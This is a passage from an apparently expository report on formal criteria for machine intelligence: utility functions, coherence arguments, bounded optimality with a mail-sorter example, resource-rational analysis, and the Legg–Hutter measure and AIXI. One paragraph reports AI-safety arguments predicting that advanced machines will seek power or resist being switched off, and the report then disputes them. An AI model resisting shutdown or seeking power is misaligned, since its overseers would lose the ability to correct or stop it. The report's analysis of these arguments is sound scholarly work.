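$$u(A, -3) > u(C, -2) > u(B, -1) > u(A, 0)$$

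The traveller prefers having the Amsterdam ticket without the £3 to having both. This preference is odd, but it fits a consistent utility function that assigns higher utility to having less money. To call her irrational, we also have to assume that she likes money. With both restrictions in place, no permitted utility function fits her behaviour, so the criterion can again rule some behaviour out.

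Each restriction is a claim about what matters. The first excludes anyone who cares how an outcome came about, such as a voter who cares about both who won and whether the count was honest. It would also prevent the post office from scoring a sorter on how long it kept letters waiting, unless the state being scored recorded the delay. Russell and Subramanian avoid this limitation by defining utility over whole histories. The second restriction explicitly assumes that more money is better.

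Allowing only utility functions with a short description is still a choice about objectives, even if it leaves most of the details to someone else. This restriction would exclude a machine whose behaviour follows no pattern, because the list of its histories would be extremely long. But the useless sorter would still pass, because "letters in bin 3" is a very short description. A utility function that captures human tastes might be too complicated to pass.

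The criterion therefore excludes no behaviour unless somebody has said something about what counts as valuable. The restriction need not be a full prescribed objective. For example, "more money is better, other things being equal" leaves much undecided but still rules out some objectives.

### Describing a machine and building one

Meeting the criterion may not require a machine to pursue a utility function. Russell writes that an agent satisfying the axioms "can be viewed as having a utility function". Under this wording, a utility function can describe the agent without being represented inside it. For example, one sorter might calculate the expected score of each bin before every delivery. An engineer could record all its choices in a table and install the table in a second sorter, which looks up each choice. If both are fast enough, they have the same agent function and the same utility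 function describes both, but only the first represents an objective and uses it to choose.

Some writers on AI safety have drawn a stronger conclusion from what they call coherence arguments. They usually argue that an agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes pick a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. They add that a sufficiently advanced machine would not make such mistakes, and conclude that it will be describable as maximizing expected utility. They often also predict that it will seek power or resist being switched off.

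*There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. A separate argument is needed to show that breaking an axiom leads to losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rest on assumptions that may be false.

The essay concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what the essay calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. Economists who treat preferences as nothing more than choices can reply that completeness holds automatically because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy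 explains, the agent has to choose something. The extra dollar makes this reply less convincing, because it reveals whether the agent is indifferent or has a preferential gap, which a single forced choice would hide.

Someone might exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would leave it with something it likes less than what it had at the start. But none of its preferences requires either swap, and it can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, this policy defeats every money pump against incomplete preferences. The policy also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming trades and it can reason ahead about them. I find this a persuasive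 answer to the claim that an advanced machine must have complete preferences. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, but that is a modest requirement for an advanced machine.

This seems to conflict with the argument about the mail sorter, because if any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so does the behaviour of an agent with incomplete preferences. The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are the egg, the album and the dollar, a utility function could be informative, but no single one represents this agent's preferences. If outcomes are whole histories, a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does will always fit its behaviour, as it would a rock's, but it doesn't help predict what the agent will do next.

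A weaker version of the coherence argument may survive. Rohin Shah denied that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. In reply, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that they imply a pressure in that direction. This is more plausible than a guarantee, but the strength of the pressure depends on circumstances. For example, company boards compete hard for profit but decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director has them. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because few outsiders can exploit these circular preferences and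 voting has other advantages.

The pressure is probably much stronger when people train a machine by scoring its results. A machine that spends resources going round in circles gets a lower score, so training tends to remove the habit. Training would remove a preference for circles as such for the same reason, even though a utility function over histories could represent it. This is a good reason to expect trained machines to behave as if they cared about results, but only if the trainers chose to score results.

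## Bounded optimality: success as the best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational machine would always take the best action, however much computing it needed to find it, but real machines run out of time. Bounded optimality instead sets a standard that a real machine can meet. The machine should have the program that does best on average out of all the programs it could run. If a slow decision leads to a worse outcome, the program's score falls. An essay published by Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

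### Thinking about what to think about

One way to allow for limited time is to keep the idea of a best decision but deduct the value lost while computing it. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, describes a computer system that helps look after an intensive care patient whose breathing is changing quickly. The system must estimate how likely a certain condition is before it decides on a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the system should stop computing at the peak.

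The best computing method also depends on how urgent the patient's case is. Horvitz compares a simulation that becomes very precise given enough time with a rougher method that improves faster at the start. The simulation is the better choice while the patient can wait, but the rougher method is better if the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule may be better than any computed answer.

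I. J. Good had already named this kind of standard "type II" rationality in 1971, to distinguish it from perfect, or "type I", rationality. Type II rationality maximizes expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian call it metalevel rationality, and picture one machine that reasons about the world and another that chooses which computations the first should perform.

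Choosing which computations to run also takes computation. Suppose a chess program has three minutes for a move. On Russell and Subramanian's reading of Good, it must examine whichever sequence of positions leads to the best move it could find in that time. Identifying that sequence would require a good deal of information about what the positions will reveal, and working this out may take longer than choosing a move. If a second machine made this choice, a third could limit the time the second spends, but the third's computations would take time too, and a fourth would have to limit those. Horvitz noted the same problem in a footnote, where he wrote that designers would have to limit this extra effort by experiment or rule of thumb, because otherwise the analysis would regress forever.

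Good proposed a fairly simple and nearly practical procedure for chess, but Russell and Subramanian point out that it is far from optimal. They find it hard to see how a type II agent could justify settling for suboptimal deliberation in a single decision. It is easy to justify over many decisions, because a chess program with a rough rule for when to stop thinking may lose a game because of that rule and still win more games in a season than it would with any cleverer rule on the same computer.

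Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs. A program includes whatever it does to control its own computation, and the designer scores it by what happens when it runs. If it spends too long choosing what to compute, it runs out of time and its score drops, so the designer doesn't have to add another level of reasoning to check the one below. In the 2017 interview, Russell said that there is no answer to the question of which action a machine should take when it can't work out which is best, because the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a machine with limited resources. A designer can only ask which configuration will do best on average across the decisions the machine will face.

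A machine's limits can change which behaviour is best, as a result from game theory shows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. When players with unlimited reasoning power play a known number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states, provided that number isn't too large compared with the number of rounds. They regard this as a bounded optimality result in which memory, rather than speed, is the scarce resource.

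### The definition

A bounded-optimal agent has the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$M$ is the machine, which Russell and Subramanian call the architecture. At each time step, it takes in what the agent perceives, updates the internal state of the program it is running and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still computing. $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run, and $l$ is one of them. $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, each with its probability.

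$V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running $l$ on $M$ in those environments. To calculate it, the designer works out the agent function $\mathit{Agent}(l, M)$ that the program produces on this machine, including all its delays, and then scores that function as before:

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = V(\mathit{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E})$$

Perfect rationality compares all agent functions, including those that no program could produce in time. Bounded optimality differs only in restricting the comparison to functions that some program on $M$ produces.

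A best program always exists if the machine is finite. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, set to play chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. Eight megabytes is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but every one has an expected score, and a finite list of scores has a highest score. With infinitely many programs there might be no highest score, because the scores could run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without reaching 1. If several programs tie for the highest score, each is bounded-optimal.

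Other researchers had stated the idea less formally. Russell and Subramanian quote Horvitz's 1987 description of bounded optimality as "the optimization of computational utility", given assumptions about the expected problems and the limits on reasoning. In the intensive-care paper, Horvitz applies the term to a system that picks the most valuable of its available strategies for a given problem. The page *Bounded optimality* on his website describes the broader goal of doing well over a sequence of challenges, such as those in an agent's lifetime, and credits the same paper with introducing it.

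Russell and Eric Wefald came closer to the 1995 definition in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They required the agent's program to be "a solution to the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture". According to a summary by Furcy (1999), they also proposed redefining the field of AI as the design of such agents. Russell and Subramanian then supplied definitions of machine, program and environment that make it possible to prove that a particular agent meets the standard.

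Bounded optimality is easily confused with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited time and powers of thought. Simon mostly studied satisficing, which means searching only until one finds an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". For certain problems, researchers could calculate the best level. Russell and Subramanian object that the rest of the design stayed the same, so nobody could ask whether a different kind of program would do better. Under their definition, a satisficing program is bounded-optimal only if it outscores every other program the machine can run.

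### Whose objective it is

The utility function is still part of the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. Russell and Subramanian care first about what an agent does, not what it thinks or "whether it thinks at all". One reason they give is that some researchers, including Rodney Brooks, held that a machine can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. A definition that required those abilities would have ruled out this view in advance.

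Bounded optimality therefore leaves the objective open, as perfect rationality did, and any deterministic program is still optimal for some utility function. Considering only programs the machine can run doesn't make the criterion more informative until someone specifies what counts as valuable.

The designer also has to fix the objective before choosing a program, because the programs can't be ranked without it. The chosen program may contain no trace of that objective. Horvitz's system, by contrast, explicitly represents the losses caused by delay and uses them to choose a method. Either design could be bounded-optimal. Storing an objective takes memory and consulting it takes time, so the best program for a small machine may well be a set of fixed responses, even where a larger machine would do better with the objective stored in its program.

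### Three rules and a deadline

An example from the 1995 paper shows how the optimization works. A machine has three rules for reading addresses. A rule's quality is its expected score. If a correct delivery scores 1 and a misdelivery 0, this is the share of letters the rule gets right. Rule $r_1$ takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, $r_2$ takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and $r_3$ takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it does, the machine must act on the best recommendation it has so far.

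A program is a sequence of rules. Suppose the machine runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$, which finish after 2 and 7 seconds. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between those times, when only $r_1$ has finished, and a 30% chance that it comes later, when $r_2$ has finished too. In the remaining 20% of cases the machine has no recommendation and scores 0. The value of the program is

$$V(r_1 r_2) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

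No sequence scores higher than 0.25. Adding $r_3$ at the end changes nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. Running $r_3$ alone gives 0.21, because $r_3$, though the most accurate rule, has time to finish for only three letters in ten. Running $r_2$ alone also gives 0.25.

The rest of this example is this report's own calculation, not Russell and Subramanian's. Suppose the post office now scores a misrouted letter −1, while still scoring a rejected letter 0 and a correct delivery 1. A rule that is right with probability $p$ now scores $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so $r_1$ scores −0.6, $r_2$ scores 0 and $r_3$ scores 0.4. The machine, the rules and the arrival times are unchanged. The table shows the average results for 100 letters under four programs, assuming that a letter goes to the reject bin if no rule has finished.

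| Program | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Original score per letter | Score if misrouting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, then $r_2$ | 25 | 55 | 20 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| $r_2$ only | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reject by default, run $r_3$ | 21 | 9 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The best program now rejects by default and runs $r_3$, which scores 0.12. The program that ran $r_1$ and then $r_2$ scores −0.30, which is worse than rejecting every letter. Under the original utility function, that program's 55 misrouted letters scored the same as rejected letters, so $r_1$ did no harm by guessing.

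A small change in the objective can change the best program. If the penalty for misrouting is less than a quarter of a point, running $r_2$ alone is best. Between a quarter of a point and about 2.3 points, $r_3$ is best, and above that the best policy is to reject everything. A sorter running $r_1$ and $r_2$ would keep running them in all these cases, because it doesn't represent the penalty for misrouting. Someone at the post office would have to notice the change and install another program.

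### Proofs and a simulated sorting office

With three rules, one can check every sequence by hand. Russell and Subramanian prove general results for agents that run rules in a fixed order and face a series of separate decisions. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single most accurate rule that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but every second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty. Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain, because the agent can act on a quick rule's result if time runs out while a slower rule is still running.

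For uncertain deadlines, they show that at least one of the best sequences runs its rules in order of increasing quality. This still leaves $2^n$ sequences for $n$ rules, or about a trillion for 40 rules. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by building a table of the best value of any sequence that ends with each rule at each possible time, using earlier entries to compute later ones. The work grows in proportion to $n^2L$, where $L$ is the total running time of all the rules. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million.

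Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks of this kind. A network that ran for $t$ seconds read an address correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is about 59% after one second and 99% after five. Letters arrived at random intervals, and the average interval varied from one test to the next. An existing machine used a single network, so they compared their best sequence with the best single network. They also tried two rules of thumb. One chose the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters, and the other chose the network that would finish in time for 90%. All four programs could reject a letter if no network had finished.

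The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence scored about 7% higher, without any extra computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, it did better because it rejected fewer of them. It also handled irregular arrivals much better, and its performance hardly changed as the intervals became more variable. The rules of thumb were less reliable. The 50% rule matched the best single network when letters arrived very quickly but did far worse when the average interval exceeded five seconds. The 90% rule did poorly with fast arrivals and caught up at slower rates.

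The 7% figure depends on an invented accuracy curve, so it is weak evidence of how much a real post office would gain. The proof of optimality also covers less than the general definition might suggest. The machine in these theorems can run only fixed sequences of the rules it has been given, and the winning program beats every other such sequence. A program that first checked how clear the handwriting was and then picked a suitable network might do better, but this machine can't run it. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they have dealt with "only very simple agents".

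They also show that a designer can learn the rules from examples instead of knowing them beforehand. Suppose that, with high probability, each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with the same running time, and its estimated quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of its true quality. The resulting program then falls short of the best one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. If both errors are at most 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03. Here the learning takes place outside the agent, before the machine starts work.

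### A looser standard

An exact optimum can depend on trivial details of the machine. Computer scientists avoid the same problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time needed to sort a list grows with the square of its length or much more slowly, but not whether one multiplication takes slightly longer than another. Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality so that it also ignores constant factors.

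A program $l$ meets this standard if there are a speed-up factor $k$ and a level of complexity $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n$ greater than $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times faster. In other words, there must be a single speedup $k$ that would let the program match any rival in all hard enough environments. A program that needed twice the speed on one problem, four times on a harder one and eight times on the next, without limit, would not meet the standard. For ordinary problems, where a program has to produce a correct answer and sooner is better, the standard is the same as the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

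Such a program may still depend on a particular deadline. Russell and Subramanian therefore construct a universal program that works for a family of deadlines and time costs. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in turn. None of the three rules above can finish within 1 second, $r_1$ is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and $r_3$ is best for 8, so the universal program runs $r_1$ twice and then $r_3$.

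Doubling the deadlines limits the waste. Suppose a rival reaches its answer after 5 seconds. The next deadline is 8 seconds, and the universal program completes every stage through that one in at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it takes less than 4 seconds. The same argument works for any time, so a fourfold speed-up is enough when the component programs are exactly optimal. If they are only asymptotically optimal, the required factor is larger but still fixed.

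The word "universal" covers only changes in how utility depends on time. Every utility function in the family must rank the available actions in the same order. Changing the penalty for misrouting breaks this condition, because acting on $r_1$ was better than rejecting a letter under the original utility function and is worse under the new one. If the next letter arrives after one second, the universal program on the fourfold machine will have finished only $r_1$ and will act on it. Under the new function it then scores −0.6 on average, while a machine that rejects the letter scores 0.

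In some cases the program needs a little information about the objective while it runs. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount and no signal marks the deadline, the program can't determine when to stop without that information. Russell and Subramanian give it a target quality, which they call an aspiration level, and it acts once it reaches the target. The program therefore represents a small part of what the designer wants.

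### People as programs for a brain

Psychologists have used the same definition to explain human thinking. In many experiments since the 1970s, people have broken the rules of probability and expected utility in systematic ways. Even the best program for a limited machine makes mistakes by the standard of perfect rationality, and some of these human errors may be of the same kind.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, replace the machine $M$ with a brain and the set of programs with the set of minds that the brain could support. The best mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. As nobody can calculate that, they also give a version for single decisions. Out of the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that a brain $B$ can carry out, the best is

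$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in \mathcal{H}_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\mathrm{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] \right)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_B$ is the set of available heuristics, $u$ is the utility of the result, and the cost is what the person could have done with the same time and mental effort.

This resembles Good's type II rationality, and it would lead to the same regress if people had to solve the equation before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths say that people don't have to, because for most decisions they can use a good heuristic they already have from evolution, childhood development and learning. They suggest that people may also need heuristics for choosing between heuristics.

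For example, a person who wants to win at least $5 has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Someone with unlimited time would compare all seven. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Caplin and colleagues showing that this kind of satisficing, with an aspiration level that adapts to the situation, is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which information takes time or effort to gather.

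Other findings fit less well. When people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, researchers can calculate how much evidence people should gather to earn the most points per second. People gather more than this, which contradicts the common complaint that they decide too hastily but still misses the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the approach as a method for building models rather than a finished theory of the mind.

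Russell mentioned a risk of this method in the interview when he said that "if you make enough assumptions", you can show that so-called mistakes come from a well-designed program. When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to revise their assumptions about the problem or the brain's limits and try again. If researchers could adjust the limits freely, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal, just as a free choice of utility function makes every machine perfectly rational. The explanation is convincing when researchers have measured the limits independently, for example by timing mental operations in a different task, and the model then predicts errors that they did not use to build it.

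The utility function also comes from a different source. A post office can specify what it wants from a sorter, but no one has specified what the brain should do. Lieder and Griffiths therefore start with a hypothesis about what people are trying to achieve with some part of their thinking. If the hypothesis is wrong, a strategy that suits people's actual goal will look like a mistake.

### Finding the best program

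The strongest practical objection to bounded optimality is that designers can rarely find the optimum. A finite list of programs must contain a best one, but nobody can test them all when the number of programs has 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer kinds of agent. Finding the optimum can be difficult even for sequences of rules. John Binder showed that an algorithm may need an exponential number of questions if it can learn about the deadlines only by asking for the probabilities of individual times.

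The designer is a bounded agent too. Searching for programs takes time and money, and at some point the designer has to stop without knowing whether a better program exists. In this sense the regress has moved from the machine to the designer. It is less of a problem there, because the designer can spend months on a program that will make millions of decisions, whereas a machine that deliberates about its own deliberation spends time on this at every decision. But the need for rules of thumb remains, and methods that give up a guarantee of optimality may be more useful in practice. In Russell's technique of rational metareasoning, a program performs whichever computation it expects to improve its decision fastest. He reported very good results in game playing, although he and Subramanian had written that there is no reason to suppose such techniques optimal "in any sense".

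The best program also depends on the environments the designer expects. Suppose the designer of the three-rule sorter believes every letter allows 8 seconds. The best program is then $r_3$ alone, with a score of 0.7. If the letters actually come every 6.5 seconds, $r_3$ never finishes and the sorter scores 0, while $r_2$ would have scored 0.5. A designer who is unsure can include both possibilities in $\mathbf{E}$ and give each a probability, but those probabilities are assumptions too. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar adjustment for people, judging a heuristic by the information a person and their ancestors have had about the world instead of by the world as it is.

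Russell and Subramanian left open whether learning inside the machine solves this problem. They suggest that a program too small to hold everything it needs may never settle into a stable best form, and will have to keep rewriting itself as its current version becomes obsolete. Their results on learning also assume that letters keep coming from the same distribution. But an agent's actions can change what it meets next, and in 1995 little was known about learning in that situation.

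Another difficulty with bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence is that it measures how well a program uses its machine, not how much the machine can do. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program from the sorting example would score about 0.55 under the original utility function, more than twice the 0.25 that the best program achieves on the slower machine. But $r_3$ alone would score about 0.58 on the fast machine, so the universal program is not bounded-optimal there, while the best program on the slower machine is bounded-optimal despite its much lower score. This makes sense for an engineer who has to work with a particular computer, but less sense for anyone who wants to know which of two machines is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter left resource limits out of their definition.

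In 2016, Russell still considered bounded optimality closer than perfect rationality to the informal notion of intelligence, and better at narrowing the gap between theory and practice. A year later, he named it and rational metareasoning as the two contributions from the late 1980s and early 1990s that he was most proud of. He valued it as a definition that "would necessarily have a solution" and that researchers could start to work on with very restricted machines and environments.

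## Universal intelligence: success as earning reward across all computable environments

Bounded optimality compares programs for one machine, so it doesn't help compare a fly, a person and a chess computer. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for all three that measured more than skill at one task. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

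*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) starts from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. It quotes six, including W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and W. V. Bingham's ability to solve new problems. Legg and Hutter find that the definitions share three features. An agent deals with something outside itself. It can succeed or fail there, which implies that it has some kind of goal. And it doesn't fully know its environment in advance, since otherwise it would have nothing to learn. Their informal definition combines the three by treating intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

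Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but then "the agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences." This is a good reason to think an observer needs a standard of success to detect intelligence, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a goal of its own, since a chess program that only copies grandmasters' moves can still win points.

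### From the definition to a formula

In the formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is an agent function that may choose at random. It gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The environment, $\mu$, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1.

To score an agent in one environment, we add up its rewards, but which agent scores higher can depend on how many cycles we count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. Reinforcement learning researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards at a chosen rate. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition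 without an adjustable rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The weight of early rewards relative to later ones is then part of each environment's definition. The agent's value in an environment, $V_\mu^\pi$, is its expected total reward there.

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter conclude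 that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent.

An agent can reason well in this sense and still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter want a measure that favours the sensible player on average. Their measure gives more weight to a game in which "yes" always wins the note, because that game has a shorter description than one in which the questioner shoots at the thirteenth note.

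They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to store it whole. If $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of an environment, its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of complexity 20 about one in a million. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

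$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of admitted environments. This has the same form as the expected utility of an agent function, but Legg and Hutter specify the environments, their weights and the scoring rule instead of leaving them open.

The weights also answer an objection by Bruce Edmonds, who argued that the "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, these theorems show that no method beats any other when we average over all problems equally. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't average equally. But this means that one agent can outrank another only because of the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to motivate the measure. The number sequence doesn't strongly support that appeal either, because an examiner chose it to have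 a simple answer and nobody chose the world's problems that way.

### Simple agents and a perfect one

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores badly because it misses even the most obvious regularities. Deep Blue also gets a very low score. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is only one environment, and its complexity gives it a small weight. Deep Blue can't learn even trivial patterns in other environments. A crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue.

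Legg and Hutter then improve the crude learner step by step. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner can't discover this because it doesn't remember its previous action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that looks only one step ahead will normally rest, but one that looks two steps ahead will climb. At each stage, the more capable agent generally has the higher score.

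AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. He and Legg derived the measure from it. AIXI begins with every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that it learns by eliminating programs that conflict with what has happened so far. Before each action, it works out how the remaining programs would respond to everything it might do next, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

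Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, calculating the expected rewards would take hopelessly long. AIXI is therefore a different kind of ideal from a bounded-optimal program, which a real machine can run. Researchers still use AIXI to mark the top of the scale of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it the theoretical limit of superintelligence, and takes inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score to justify fairly coarse categories of machine ability below that limit.

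### A distribution over goals

The criterion adds up reward over all the environments. Each environment has its own rule for paying reward, so winning at chess, curing a disease and alternating between two buttons can all be goals. The criterion prescribes no single goal, but it does prescribe a distribution over goals, because somebody has to choose the reference machine that determines how much each goal counts. The weights depend only on the length of programs, not on what anyone cares about. Alternating between two buttons counts for far more than curing a disease, because simulating a patient takes a much longer program.

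Within an environment, the rule for giving reward stays the same while the agent runs, although it may reward different things at different times.

The formula does not require the agent to represent any of this. It covers anything that turns histories into actions, and Legg and Hutter say they would accept an absurdly large table of stored answers if it performed well. They assume more in their informal argument, where they describe intelligence as taking effect when an agent has an objective that it "actively pursues". In practice, a machine must also respond to reward to score highly. Some environments show the agent the same things and differ only in which actions they reward, so an agent that ignores its rewards can't tell them apart. The criterion therefore comes closer than perfect rationality or bounded optimality to requiring a pursued objective, although a big enough table could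 respond to rewards without representing a goal.

### Changing the reference machine

A reference machine works like a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short, so chess gets a large weight.

An invented example shows how the choice of reference machine can change a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments. The first rewards action A and has complexity 2, and the second rewards action B and has complexity 3. Each gives a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which adds up to 1. An agent that always chooses A earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so it scores $2^{-2} \times 1 = 1/4$. An agent that always chooses B scores $2^{-3} \times 1 = 1/8$. On another reference machine, the program for the second environment may be the shorter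 one. If the two complexities are swapped, the agent that always chooses B scores 1/4 and the agent that always chooses A scores 1/8.

A third agent tries A and switches permanently to B if A gives no reward. It earns 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, where it misses only the first reward.

| Agent | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/4 | 1/8 |
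| Always B | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A, then B if A doesn't pay | 5/16 | 1/4 |

Changing the machine halves the score of the agent that always chooses A but reduces the learner's score by only a fifth. Legg and Hutter hoped for a similar pattern in general. They admitted that a new reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which can cope with many environments.

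They had some reason for this hope. Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines alters the complexity of an environment by no more than the length of the translator. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based, makes a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate, and changing machines raises that limit only by a constant.

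Acting is harder than predicting because an agent sees only the results of what it did, while someone predicting the next number sees the right answer even after a wrong guess. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no guarantee similar to the one for prediction. Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence measure, and Leike describe their results as "entirely negative".

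Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they choose a reference machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never learns whether it is in this environment, because everything it observes also fits normal environments. If this environment has about 99% of the weight and the normal ones share the remaining 1%, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most about 0.01, because it almost certainly ends all reward. AIXI therefore follows the policy if doing so has a higher expected value than that.

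AIXI can follow a very bad policy. Suppose it earns a reward for each digit it correctly predicts in a string of zeros and ones, and the policy gets only every third digit right. That is enough reward to keep AIXI following the policy, so it does worse than someone guessing by tossing a coin.

Three conclusions about the measure follow:

- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost the minimum on a measure that uses another.
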